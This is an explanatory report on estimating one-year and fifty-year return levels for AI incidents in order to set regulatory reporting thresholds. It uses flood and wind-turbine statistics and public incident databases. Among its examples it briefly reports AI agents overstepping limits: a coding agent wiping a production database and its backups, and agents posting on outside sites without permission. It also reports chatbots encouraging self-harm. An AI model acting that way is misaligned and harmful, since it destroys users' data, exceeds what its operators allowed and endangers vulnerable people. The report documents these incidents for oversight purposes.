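# Return levels for rare AI incidents and the setting of reporting thresholds

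## What a return level is and what "once a year" means

A return level is the severity that events of some kind exceed, on average, once in a stated length of time. For example, hydrologists use "fifty-year flood" for the river discharge that is exceeded once every fifty years on average, and wind engineers use "fifty-year gust" in the same way for wind speed. Some engineers call a return level a return value. An event above the level is an exceedance, and the stated length of time is the return period, which is the average time between exceedances, counting every one.

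Engineers use return levels to design structures. Every bridge, dike or wind turbine has a design load, which it must be built to withstand. There is no obvious maximum to design for, since a stronger storm is always conceivable, so design codes often set the load at a return level instead. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Return Period* describes the return period as a widely used way to specify in guidelines how safe a structure must be. In its worked exercise, regulations prescribe a return period of 25 years for the nitrogen concentration that a water treatment plant must handle, which leaves a 4% chance of a higher concentration in any one year.

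Laws now oblige some developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to report serious failures to a public authority. Any such duty needs a reporting threshold, which sets the kind or severity of event that the developer must report. Legislators have defined these thresholds by the kind and amount of harm. One could also describe a threshold by frequency, by comparing it with the one-year level, the severity that incidents exceed about once a year. This would apply an engineering method to a field with different data and aims, and would not describe how legislators chose their thresholds.

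An engineer calculates a return level to build something that will survive it, whereas an authority would use one to decide which failures it wants to hear about after they happen. A level that loads almost never reach is useful to the engineer. But a reporting threshold that events almost never cross would produce almost no reports, so the natural candidate here is the one-year level rather than the fifty-year level.

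### The fifty-year load of a wind turbine

Wind turbines make a good worked example because the arithmetic is short. The main international design standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Wind energy generation systems* (2019), aims for an appropriate level of protection against damage over a turbine's planned lifetime. Bos and Veldkamp (2016) explain in *A method to find the 50-year extreme load during production* that the standard requires designers to establish the fifty-year extreme load while the turbine is running, for example the furthest that a blade tip bends. Bierbooms, in *The determination of the extreme loads on wind turbines*, defines this as the load level that the turbine exceeds on average once every fifty years.

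To turn that into a probability, engineers divide time into short intervals, usually ten minutes long, and record the largest load in each. A year of 365 days has 6 × 24 × 365 = 52,560 such intervals. The one-year load is the level exceeded in one interval per year on average, which is a fraction 1/52,560 of all intervals, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. Fifty years contain 2,628,000 intervals, so the fifty-year load is exceeded in a fraction of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. Bos and Veldkamp point out that a designer who wants to find the fifty-year load by plain simulation has to simulate more than 2.6 million ten-minute wind fields.

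The interval need not be ten minutes. With hourly intervals, the one-year fraction would be 1/8,760 but the load would hardly change, because this fraction and the ten-minute one both correspond to about one exceedance a year.

The fraction is an average over all conditions, calm and stormy, and can hide large differences between them. Bierbooms calculates it by weighting the chance of an exceedance at each wind speed by the share of time that wind blows. In one of his examples, the turbine would exceed the fifty-year load every two months if the wind always blew at one particular speed, and once in 3,000 years if it always blew at another. A single return level for an AI system would similarly average over all its uses, including some in which serious failures are fairly likely and others in which they are almost impossible.

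For one simulated wind turbine, the fifty-year load is only about a tenth larger than the one-year load. *The risks of extreme load extrapolation* (van Eijk, Bos and Bierbooms, 2017) uses 96 simulated years of a 5-megawatt reference turbine, over five million ten-minute maxima, to study the overturning moment at the base of the tower, the turning force that acts to tip it over. It puts the fifty-year level at 115 meganewton-metres, and the parameters of its fitted curve imply a one-year level of about 104. This ratio is specific to the tower and its climate and should not be expected elsewhere.

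Engineers use short and long return periods for different jobs. Long ones set the loads that a structure must survive on its own. For offshore oil and gas structures, the standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2015) deals with extreme conditions whose return periods are considerably longer than the structure's service life. Longer return periods make exceedances less likely during that life. For example, a turbine that stands for twenty years will meet about twenty exceedances of its one-year load on average, but the chance that it meets at least one exceedance of its fifty-year load is 1 − exp(−20/50), or 33%. That chance is still not small, and designers also multiply the loads by a safety factor before they check the structure against them.

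Turbine designers sometimes use a short return period for situations in which something else has already gone wrong. *Design Load Basis for onshore turbines* (Hansen, Thomsen and colleagues, 2015) lists the situations that the Technical University of Denmark simulates under the standard's third edition. A parked turbine facing roughly into the wind has to withstand the fifty-year wind speed. The list uses the one-year wind speed when the parked turbine points 20 degrees away from the wind, or when its rotor is locked and the wind may come from any side. This is presumably because such a situation and a strong wind rarely occur together. If a rotor is locked 1% of the time, regardless of the weather, a one-year wind will coincide with a locked rotor about once a century. For a parked turbine that has lost its grid connection, however, the list keeps the fifty-year wind speed and lowers the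 safety factor from 1.35 to 1.1.

In all of these cases, the one-year level marks a routine condition rather than a disaster, and a turbine meets it many times in its life.

### Two ways of counting

So far, "once in fifty years" has been based on a count of every exceedance. Hydrologists have long had a second way of counting. The choice between the two makes almost no difference for a fifty-year flood, but the definition of a one-year flood works with only one of them.

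Langbein (1949) compared two ways of selecting floods from a record in *Annual Floods and the Partial-Duration Flood Series*, a short US Geological Survey paper. The first method keeps only the highest flood of each year, even though the second-highest flood of a wet year can be larger than the highest of many dry years. The second lists every flood above a chosen base, however many occur in one year, provided that the water drops substantially between peaks.

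Under the first method, each year is a single trial in which the river either exceeds the level or doesn't. TU Delft derives the return period this way. If the chance of an exceedance in any year is p, the chance that the first one comes in year t is (1 − p)^(t − 1) × p, and the average wait is 1/p years. For a fifty-year flood, p is 2%. For a one-year flood, 1/p is 1, so p is also 1, which means the river must exceed the level every year.

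Very few levels can meet that condition, and none is of much use. Langbein notes that this method makes the one-year flood the lowest annual maximum on record. That level falls whenever a milder year occurs. The method would fail for AI incidents, because a single year without a recorded incident would reduce the one-year level to zero. It also cannot express return periods shorter than a year.

Counting every exceedance removes the difficulty. The one-year flood is then the level that floods exceed once a year on average. Langbein estimates it as the Nth-largest flood in a record of N years, such as the tenth-largest in ten years of data. A year with no exceedances is consistent with this definition, because other years can have more than one. Levels for six months or one month can be defined the same way. The wind-turbine calculation already worked this way. It too treats each interval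 as a trial, but the trials last ten minutes instead of a year, so p is tiny and a year can contain several exceedances or none.

The two counts are linked by what hydrologists now call Langbein's formula, and the argument for it takes only a few steps. Suppose a river has n floods a year on average, and that ε of these, on average, exceed some level. Each flood then has a chance ε/n of exceeding it. The chance that none of the year's n floods does so is (1 − ε/n)^n, which is very close to e^(−ε) when ε is small compared with n. The year's highest flood therefore exceeds the level with probability 1 − e^(−ε). Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, write T for the average interval found from annual maxima and ARI, the average recurrence interval, for the one found from all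 exceedances. Since T is one over the yearly probability and ARI is 1/ε, the result is

1/T = 1 − exp(−1/ARI)

ARI is the quantity that return period means when every event counts. The table gives values that Langbein worked out from the relation.

| Average interval between all exceedances (ARI), years | Chance of at least one exceedance in a year | Average interval from annual maxima (T), years |
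|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 1.16 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 39.4% | 2.54 |
| 5 | 18.1% | 5.52 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 50.5 |

An event that happens once a year on average has an interval of 1.58 years when calculated from annual maxima, which is 58% longer. An event that happens once in fifty years on average has an interval of about 50.5 years, only 1% longer. As events become rarer, the gap shrinks towards half a year, which is a negligible part of a long interval. The methods differ because annual maxima miss every exceedance that shares a year with a larger one, and few rare events do. Langbein considered the difference inconsequential for intervals above about five years. Dell'Aira and colleagues put the limit nearer ten years, and report that Australian and American guidelines recommend counting all exceedances for more frequent events.

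The formula also lets someone who has only annual maxima find the one-year level. The annual maximum exceeds that level with a probability of 63%, so it is the level at T = 1.58. Using T = 1 gives the useless minimum described above, and rounding up to T = 2 gives the level for about 1.45 years. The relation holds for any distribution of severities, which is useful for incidents because nobody knows that distribution well, but it does depend on an assumption about the timing of events.

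### How a yearly average spreads over actual years

The assumption is that exceedances follow a Poisson process: they come independently of one another and at a constant average rate. With a rate of λ a year, the chance of exactly k exceedances in a given year is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. At one a year this gives

- no exceedance: 37%
- exactly one: 37%
- two or more: 26%

More than a third of years contain no exceedance of the one-year level, and about one year in twelve contains three or more. The 1.58 in the table follows from the first figure, because a 37% chance of no exceedance leaves a 63% chance of at least one, and 1/0.632 is 1.58.

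With a reporting threshold at the one-year level, a year without a report is an ordinary result, and so is a year with two. Even if the true rate had doubled to two a year, 14% of years would still pass without an exceedance, so one quiet year is only weak evidence that the rate has not risen. A separate communication problem is that the public tends to hear "once a year" as a fixed schedule.

Real events are often less independent than the formula assumes. Langbein already saw that large floods tend to come in groups, and the few actual rivers that he plotted mostly lay above his theoretical curve. Dell'Aira and colleagues offer over-dispersion as a plausible explanation: the yearly counts vary more than a Poisson process allows, as they do in arid regions where dry years alternate with years of several floods. They extend the formula with a dispersion parameter ψ, which is zero for a Poisson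 process and positive when events cluster:

T = 1 / (1 − (1 + ψ/ARI)^(−1/ψ))

Their example of marked clustering has ψ = 0.8, so at a rate of one a year the variance of the yearly count is 1.8 times its mean. With these numbers, the formula gives a T of 1.92 years, up from 1.58. The average is still one a year, but the share of years with no exceedance rises from 37% to 48%, and under the same model the share with three or more rises from 8% to 12%.

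AI incidents probably cluster. One flaw in a widely used model can cause a string of failures within weeks, until the developer repairs it. Analysts then have to decide whether to count the string as one event or many. Hydrologists have faced the same question with floods. Langbein records one objection to listing all floods, which is that two peaks close together may really be a single flood, with the higher one doing the damage.

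The other half of the assumption, a constant rate, is more doubtful for a technology whose use and abilities change from month to month. Dell'Aira and colleagues prove that the formula still links the two intervals when the rate drifts, provided that one calculates both from the drifting rate. But each interval then depends on the year in which one starts to count, so "the one-year level" has no definite meaning without a date.

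A return level is also incomplete unless it states whether "once a year" means per model, per company or across the industry. When independent Poisson processes run side by side, their rates add, a property that Dell'Aira and colleagues use for rivers that flood from both snowmelt and rain. Two kinds of incident that each exceed a given severity once every two years will together exceed it once a year. Likewise, if ten developers each had the same one-year level, an authority watching all ten would see about ten exceedances of it a year. The one-year level for the whole group would be higher, at the severity that each developer exceeds only once in ten years.

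### What a frequency leaves open

A return level describes how often events pass a certain severity. It is easy to take it for something more.

Events exceed the one-year level by definition, and in 63% of years the worst event lies above it, so it is not a worst case. The level also doesn't show how far above it events go. For the turbine tower, the fifty-year moment was about a tenth larger than the one-year moment. Suppose instead that incidents cause financial losses, and that each doubling of the loss halves the rate at which incidents exceed it. A company whose one-year level is $1 million then has a fifty-year level of $50 million. Another company with the same one-year level could have a fifty-year level only about a tenth higher, as the tower did.

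A return level is not a judgement of what is acceptable either. IEC defines the "characteristic value" that designers use by a *prescribed* probability of exceedance, and a committee sets that probability. Wind data can be used to estimate the fifty-year load on a turbine, but they could not have shown the committee that fifty years, with safety factors on top, was the right degree of caution.

With AI incidents the difference is sharper, because their severity measures harm that people have already suffered, whereas a load is something a sound structure withstands. If incidents that kill someone happen about once a year, the one-year level is at about that severity, but that is no reason to regard the deaths as normal. If serious failures became more common, the one-year level would rise, and an authority that reset its threshold to the latest figure would stop hearing about events it used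 to investigate, even though they were happening more often.

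## Measuring severity and counting incidents

To calculate a return level, an analyst needs a number for the severity of each event and a rule for what counts as one event. Wind engineers measure the load on a turbine tower in newton-metres, so a load of 100 is twice a load of 50 in any weather and on any make of turbine. They count the largest load in each ten-minute interval as one event.

AI incidents have no natural unit of severity and no natural way of being counted. A coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted the work of PocketOS's customers. An analyst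 could record the severity as 30 hours, a sum of money or a number of customers, and the incident's rank among the year's failures might depend on that choice. The analyst could also count it as one incident or as one for every customer who lost data.

### Choosing a measure of harm

Deaths are the easiest harm to define and to compare between countries. But most AI incidents kill nobody, so a record of deaths would be almost all zeros, with very few nonzero values for fitting a distribution.

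Money is a finer measure, and losses vary widely. Recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, include a $13,000 extortion that used a cloned voice, a trading bot that a user tricked into transferring $200,000 in tokens, and a deepfake scam that took nearly $1 million from a pensioner in Ontario. Money has a true zero and equal units, as newton-metres do, so it is the most convenient measure for a statistical fit. It works badly for harms without a market price, such as fake sexual images of a schoolgirl.

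A count of people affected covers more kinds of harm, but it gives them all equal weight. The same database has an entry for Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and another for a stabbing that injured three pupils at a Finnish school. The attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the stabbing. By headcount, the bans were over 2,600 times as severe as the stabbing. Counting compromised systems has a similar problem, because a hospital network and a forgotten test server each count as one.

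With an ordinal scale, raters assign each incident to one of several ordered levels, so they don't need a common unit of harm. On an older scale in the AI Incident Database, "severe" harm could mean a few deaths, a significant disruption of financial or political interests across a region, or a near miss of either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* currently rates 13 categories of harm separately, including physical, financial and psychological harm, each on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic.

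Severity levels can be ranked but not extrapolated. The table shows an invented record of financial losses and two sets of dollar limits, either of which would fit the same five-level scale.

| Level | Incidents a year at this level or above | Lower limit, version A | Lower limit, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | 4 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
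| 5 | none recorded yet | $10 million | $1 billion |

Ranking is enough to find the one-year level, which lies at the bottom of level 4, but not to predict how often level 5 will occur. The rate falls fourfold with each step, so an analyst who continues the pattern will predict one level 5 incident every four years. This is reasonable in version A, where every step is a tenfold increase in loss. In version B the last step is a thousandfold increase, so a fourfold fall for each tenfold increase gives one incident every 64 years. The order of the levels and the recorded counts are identical in both versions, but the prediction also depends on the distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't fix.

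Adding different harms into one score requires weights. Suppose one incident kills a person and another costs a bank $5 million. The bank's incident is more severe if a death is weighted the same as a $2 million loss, but less severe if a death is weighted the same as a $10 million loss. Incident data cannot determine the right weight. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the tracker's severity ratings, says it does not claim that levels in different categories are equivalent. The tracker also lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which avoids adding harms together but still treats a level 4 for privacy as equal to a level 4 for physical harm.

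The alternative is to set a separate one-year level for each kind of harm. Thirteen categories would produce up to thirteen exceedances a year, or somewhat fewer if single incidents exceed several levels at once. Some categories would also have almost no data. For example, on an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported only one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment.

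Raters also disagree about severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' later consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is encouraging for automation, but the reviewers' own agreement was low. Ten incidents are a very small sample, though Mylius's earlier spot-checks also suggested that the automatic rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about a fifth of incidents.

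Rating errors distort counts most at the top of the severity scale, because minor incidents are much more common than severe ones. Suppose 1,000 incidents belong at level 2 and ten at level 4. If raters wrongly rate 2% of the level 2 incidents as level 4, the record will show about thirty severe incidents instead of ten.

### The public records in 2026

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the oldest of the three main public records and has the most human editing. It accepts near misses as well as actual harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a regular survey of new entries, reports that the database's numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The database added 148 entries in the three months to that date, up from 109 in the previous three. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide which ones qualify and which describe the same incident.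 *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions in the first half of 2026. Of these, 84% came from 123 named contributors, so the database's contents depend a good deal on what a small group of people reads.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds ratings to the incidents in the AIID. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the tracker's size at 1,600 incidents. A language model reads the AIID's reports and assigns the severity levels, a cause and a type of risk. Because the tracker covers the same cases, it has the same gaps as the AIID and can't serve as an independent check on it. Its lowest severity level, Negligible, also includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so harm that journalists failed to mention gets the same score as slight harm. The scale leaves out diffuse harms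 that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), or AIM, is about ten times larger, with around 17,000 entries in mid-September 2026. It is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then decide whether each group describes an incident, a hazard or neither. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't. Hazards made up 5,312 of the 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues checked. Hazards from September 2026 include a bank chief's warning about job losses and a US Air Force plan to buy combat drones. Such entries have no severity to measure, so an analyst would have to remove them before fitting a model.

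Much of the remaining difference in size comes from repetition. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025. Removing duplicates and articles about general trends left three individual cases.

### What the records miss

An incident reaches a public database only if someone detects the harm, recognises that AI played a part, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as within scope. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a funnel whose biases multiply. If half of the incidents reaching each of the six steps passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. Sudden, dramatic harm to people in English-speaking countries is the most likely to be included. Their hypothetical example of harm that goes unrecorded is a credit-scoring model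 that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

The effect on a one-year level depends on which incidents are missing. In the earlier example, each doubling of the loss halves the rate, and the company's true one-year level is $1 million. If the record contains a random half of the company's incidents, losses above $1 million will appear in it only once every two years on average, and the one-year level calculated from it will be $500,000. But if the press reports every large loss and misses only small ones, the calculation will still give $1 million, even though the average recorded incident will be far worse than the average real one. The record therefore only needs to be complete above the level being calculated.

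Press reports of self-driving car incidents can be compared with a compulsory record, because California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these company reports with the AIID's entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The AIID had none in 54% of months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and shifting one relative to the other by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't produce a significant correlation.

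This is good evidence that monthly press counts are a poor guide to how often such cars crash, but weaker evidence about severe incidents. The state's record presumably includes many slight bumps that no newspaper would cover, and the AIID's entries include some incidents outside California or involving Teslas under human supervision.

Incidents are also reported late. The average delay between event and report was 170 days for the self-driving cars, though the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. In mid-2026 the AIID added a wrongful arrest from 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID's totals for past years keep changing because of such late additions. The count for the latest year in any such record is therefore likely to be too low. New entries can also make incidents look more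 frequent than they were. The mid-2026 batch has a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton worked backwards through the local press, and he cautions against reading such clusters as measures of frequency.

AIM's software also assigns severity too soon. It writes the summary and severity label when it adds an entry, usually within days of the event and from at most three articles. A death in hospital a month later, or the final bill for a data breach, comes too late to change the label.

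Companies have the logs and engineers to fill many of these gaps, but they also have reasons not to. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a plaintiff's lawyer would request any written record of harm in a lawsuit. McGregor founded the AIID hoping that companies would share their incidents, and reports that after eight years they largely have not. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve a similar purpose under a legally safer name. Developers also don't always disclose failures promptly. According to an OECD entry from September 2026, OpenAI did not promptly disclose that its agents had posted on outside websites without permission.

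### One event or many

Better reporting would not settle what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reviews more than 750 entries and finds several kinds of ambiguity that come from the incidents themselves. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families, and it is unclear when the algorithm's part began or when the harm stopped. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. A translation system can repeat the same offensive mistake for thousands of people. Some harm, such as the effect of video recommendations on political debate, may be visible only across a whole society. Some facts cannot be obtained, including whether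 the harm would have happened without the AI system, so Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even under compulsory reporting.

These choices can change a count by several orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AIID for the same self-harm cases and estimate how many harmful conversations each entry represented. The model found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of that total came from two entries that described general patterns.

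Return levels are also difficult to calculate because the Poisson arithmetic assumes independent events, and the many harms that follow from one faulty update are not independent.

The usual remedy is to group events by common cause and count each group once. Paeth and colleagues describe the AIID's proposal to treat an incident as a "variant" of an earlier one if it has the same causative factors, produces similar harm and involves the same system. The AIID proposed this rule to keep its catalogue manageable, but the rule also suits a statistical record.

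Suppose a ten-year record contains ten unrelated incidents, with losses of $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. In one of those years, a faulty update also causes 40 separate losses of $3 million each. The table shows the record with and without grouping.

| | Every loss counted separately | Losses from the update grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Events above $2.5 million in ten years | 48 | 9 |
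| Average per year | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Expected share of years with none | 0.8% | 41% |
| One-year level (tenth-largest event) | $3 million | $2 million |
| Largest event | $10 million | $120 million |

Without grouping, an authority would expect nearly five large losses every year and would be surprised by the many years with none. The grouped figures describe those years much better, and they put the largest event at $120 million because grouping adds together the losses from one fault. Hydrologists can keep just the higher peak of a double-peaked flood, but the natural measure of a group's severity here is its total harm, so grouping lowers the count and makes the worst events larger.

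Deciding which incidents to group as one event takes judgement. Atherton's survey for mid-2026 lists 19 entries for errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records, many of them invented citations. All 19 could count as one event if the cause is that language models make things up. Under the variant rule most would stay separate, because they involved different tools. A practical test is whether a single repair would have prevented all the incidents in the group. AIM's automatic grouping doesn't apply such a test. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a new entry, and one OECD entry from September 2026 combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit.

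### Incidents per year and incidents per use

Even a perfect count of incidents depends on both how dangerous a system is and how much people use it. Exposure is the amount of use that can produce incidents, measured in units such as queries, agent hours or miles driven. The number of incidents in a year is the rate per unit of exposure multiplied by that year's exposure, so the count can rise while the rate falls. If a model answers 100 billion queries in one year with 10 serious incidents, and 400 billion the next year with 20, the count doubles but the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 incidents per billion queries.

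Harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm may have become more numerous even as the share of conversations that were harmful fell. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to a third. These estimates apply OpenAI's published figures for its own models to every chatbot. With rough allowances for error, the same calculation gives a probability of only 59% that the number of conversations seeking support rose while the harmful share fell.

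For self-driving cars in California, the denominator is much more reliable because companies must report their mileage. Abraham and colleagues found that the AIID's counts were flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while incidents per million miles declined, although the decline was small enough that it could be due to chance.

A return level stated in years depends on how much the model is used, even though usage isn't stated. If two models are equally safe per query and one handles twice as many queries, the busier one will have the higher one-year level. The period can instead be measured in queries, so that the return level is, for example, the severity exceeded once per 100 billion queries. For a model that answers 100 billion queries a year, this is the same as the one-year level, and it stays comparable if use grows. The yearly level is still the one that reflects how much harm the public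 suffers and how many reports an authority receives.

The measure of use in an incident rate has to fit the harm. A billion extra requests for recipes would lower a chatbot's rate of incidents per query without making it any safer for a suicidal user, which is why Mengesha and colleagues counted only the relevant conversations. Attempts at deliberate misuse are harder to count because attackers don't report them. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to use the number of "stars" that users of the software site GitHub gave to popular face-swapping tools and similar projects, which measures interest in the tools more than their use. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the volume of news is an even worse measure of use. Developers can count their own queries and agent hours, but Mengesha and colleagues found that no public figures on use exist for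 most types of harm.

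## Estimating the one-year level from a record of incidents

Langbein's rule takes the tenth-largest event in ten years of records as the one-year level. It requires no assumptions about how severities are distributed, but it does not use the exact sizes of the other incidents. With only a year or two of records, which is all any register of serious AI failures will have at first, the estimate depends on one or two events.

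Engineers often use a method called peaks over threshold, which models how often events exceed a fairly low threshold and by how much. Minor incidents accumulate quickly, and the method uses them to estimate how often worse ones happen.

### The method step by step

1. Choose a recording threshold u, the severity above which the register logs every incident.
2. Divide the number of logged incidents by the length of the record to get the yearly rate r.
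3. Subtract u from each severity and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. It has a scale s, in the same units as the severity, and a shape k, which says how heavy the tail is.
4. Calculate the level for the desired return period from u, r, s and k.

Under this distribution, an incident that is already above u exceeds it by more than y with probability

(1 + ky/s)^(−1/k)

or e^(−y/s) when k is zero. The shape makes a great difference far above the threshold. When k is 0, every further step of size s divides the probability by about 2.7, so very large incidents quickly become almost impossible. When k is 0.5, doubling a large excess only divides the probability by about four, and when k is 1, by about two. A negative k means that severity has an upper limit.

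The choice of distribution is based on a theorem that James Pickands published in 1975. Under weak conditions, the excesses over a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, whatever the distribution of the original data (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2024, *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*). An analyst can thus ignore the shape of the distribution among trivial incidents, but the theorem doesn't determine how high the threshold has to be.

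The formula for the return level takes one more step. Incidents exceed the T-year level x on average 1/T times a year, and they exceed u on average r times a year, so

r × (1 + k(x − u)/s)^(−1/k) = 1/T

Solving for x gives

x = u + (s/k) × [(rT)^k − 1]

or x = u + s × ln(rT) when k is zero. The product rT is the number of logged incidents to expect in T years. Jonathan, Randell and colleagues, in *Uncertainties in return values from extreme value analysis of peaks over threshold*, reach the same formula from annual maxima, but from that starting point it is an approximation that holds only for long return periods. If every exceedance counts, it is exact for one year too.

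### An invented register

Suppose a register logs every AI failure that costs more than $1 million, that it receives 20 a year, and that the scale of the excesses is also $1 million. The table gives the return levels, in millions of dollars, for three possible shapes.

| Shape k | One-year level | Ten-year level | Fifty-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 27 | 62 |
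| 1 | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |

Going from the lightest tail to the heaviest multiplies the one-year level by five and the fifty-year level by more than 120. The one-year level depends far less on the tail because it lies within the data. One logged incident in twenty exceeds it, so about ten of the roughly 200 incidents in a ten-year record would be above it. Only one incident in a thousand exceeds the fifty-year level, and a ten-year record will probably contain none, so the estimate of that level comes almost entirely from the fitted shape.

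The table slightly overstates the uncertainty in the one-year level because it keeps the scale fixed. Three curves fitted to the same record would have to be similar for ordinary incidents, so a curve with a heavier tail would have a smaller scale. If all three curves had the same median excess as the first, the one-year levels would range from $4 million to $14 million and the fifty-year levels from $8 million to $690 million.

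The heavy-tailed row is plausible. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of 1/k from many fields. Converted to k, they are about 1.4 to 1.7 for losses from cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and about 0.8 to 1.4 for banks' operational losses. By contrast, van Eijk and colleagues fitted a shape of only 0.026 for the turbine tower, which is why its fifty-year load was so close to its one-year load.

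AI losses could resemble either, but they seem more similar to cyber losses. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, a 2022 paper, estimates a shape of 0.96 for one database of real cyber losses, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.37. In the invented register, that interval would put the one-year level between about $9 million and $44 million, and the fifty-year level between $80 million and $9.4 billion. The one-year range is wide, but an authority could still use it to choose a threshold. The fifty-year range is too wide to be of much use.

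When k is 1 or more, the distribution has an infinite mean. Real losses are finite, but in practice the average loss in the record never settles down, because sooner or later a new incident outweighs all the earlier ones together. This is a serious problem for an insurer that wants to base premiums on expected losses, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes for AI agents. A return level doesn't have this problem, because it depends on how often losses exceed a certain size, not on their average. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on ranks over those based on averages whenever an infinite mean is possible.

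### How low the recording threshold has to be

The one-year level is easy to estimate only if the register also logs incidents well below it. Suppose k is 1 and the register accepts only incidents that cost more than $100 million. It will receive one every five years. After several decades, the authority will know that the one-year level is below $100 million, but not whether it is $2 million or $80 million.

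With r = 0.2 and T = 1, the formula still produces a number, but it does so by extending the curve down to severities that nobody recorded, which the theorem behind the curve doesn't cover. An analyst who fitted k = 0 and a scale of $100 million to these catastrophes would calculate a one-year level of minus $61 million.

A threshold may be low enough if incidents exceed it a few times a year. The generalised Pareto distribution has threshold stability, which means that if it fits the excesses over u, it also fits the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same shape and a scale of s + k(v − u). For example, when k is 0.5, raising the threshold of the invented register from $1 million to $3 million reduces the rate from 20 to five a year and increases the scale from $1 million to $2 million. The formula gives a one-year level of $7.9 million with either threshold.

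The higher threshold leaves only a quarter of the data but barely affects the precision of the one-year estimate. By the usual large-sample approximation, the standard error after ten years is about $1.2 million with either threshold. Using the tenth-largest loss in those ten years as the estimate would give a standard error of about $1.4 million, so the fitted curve is only modestly more precise. For the fifty-year level, whose true value is $62 million, raising the threshold increases the standard error from $30 million to $42 million.

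The analyst can fit the curve above a higher threshold than the register uses, but can't recover incidents that nobody logged. This favours a low recording threshold. It is also a statistical reason to collect near misses, as some have proposed, if the severity measure can include them. However, the threshold can be so low that the records just above it are too incomplete to be useful, since public databases miss many small incidents.

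Murphy and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off. A threshold that is too low biases the estimate, because the curve has to fit ordinary events that don't follow the theorem, while one that is too high leaves too few events to fit. Analysts traditionally plot the estimated shape against a range of thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the shape stays roughly constant, as it should under threshold stability. This takes judgement, because the estimates at high thresholds are so uncertain that it is hard to tell whether the shape is constant.

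The River Nidd in England is the standard example of how much the estimated shape can depend on the threshold. Its record has 154 flood peaks from 1934 to 1969. The estimated shape is about 0.5 with low thresholds, which implies a very heavy tail, and about −0.5 with high ones, which implies a maximum possible flood. Murphy and colleagues propose an automatic way to choose the threshold. For each candidate, their method resamples the excesses many times, fits a curve to each sample and measures the average gap between the curve and the sample. It selects the threshold with the smallest gap. For the Nidd, this gives a threshold near the bottom of the data and a shape of 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.46.

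An analyst who wanted only the one-year flood could avoid most of this difficulty. The Nidd record has 154 peaks, at 4.4 a year, so it covers about 35 years, and the one-year flood is roughly the 35th-largest peak, whatever the shape of the tail.

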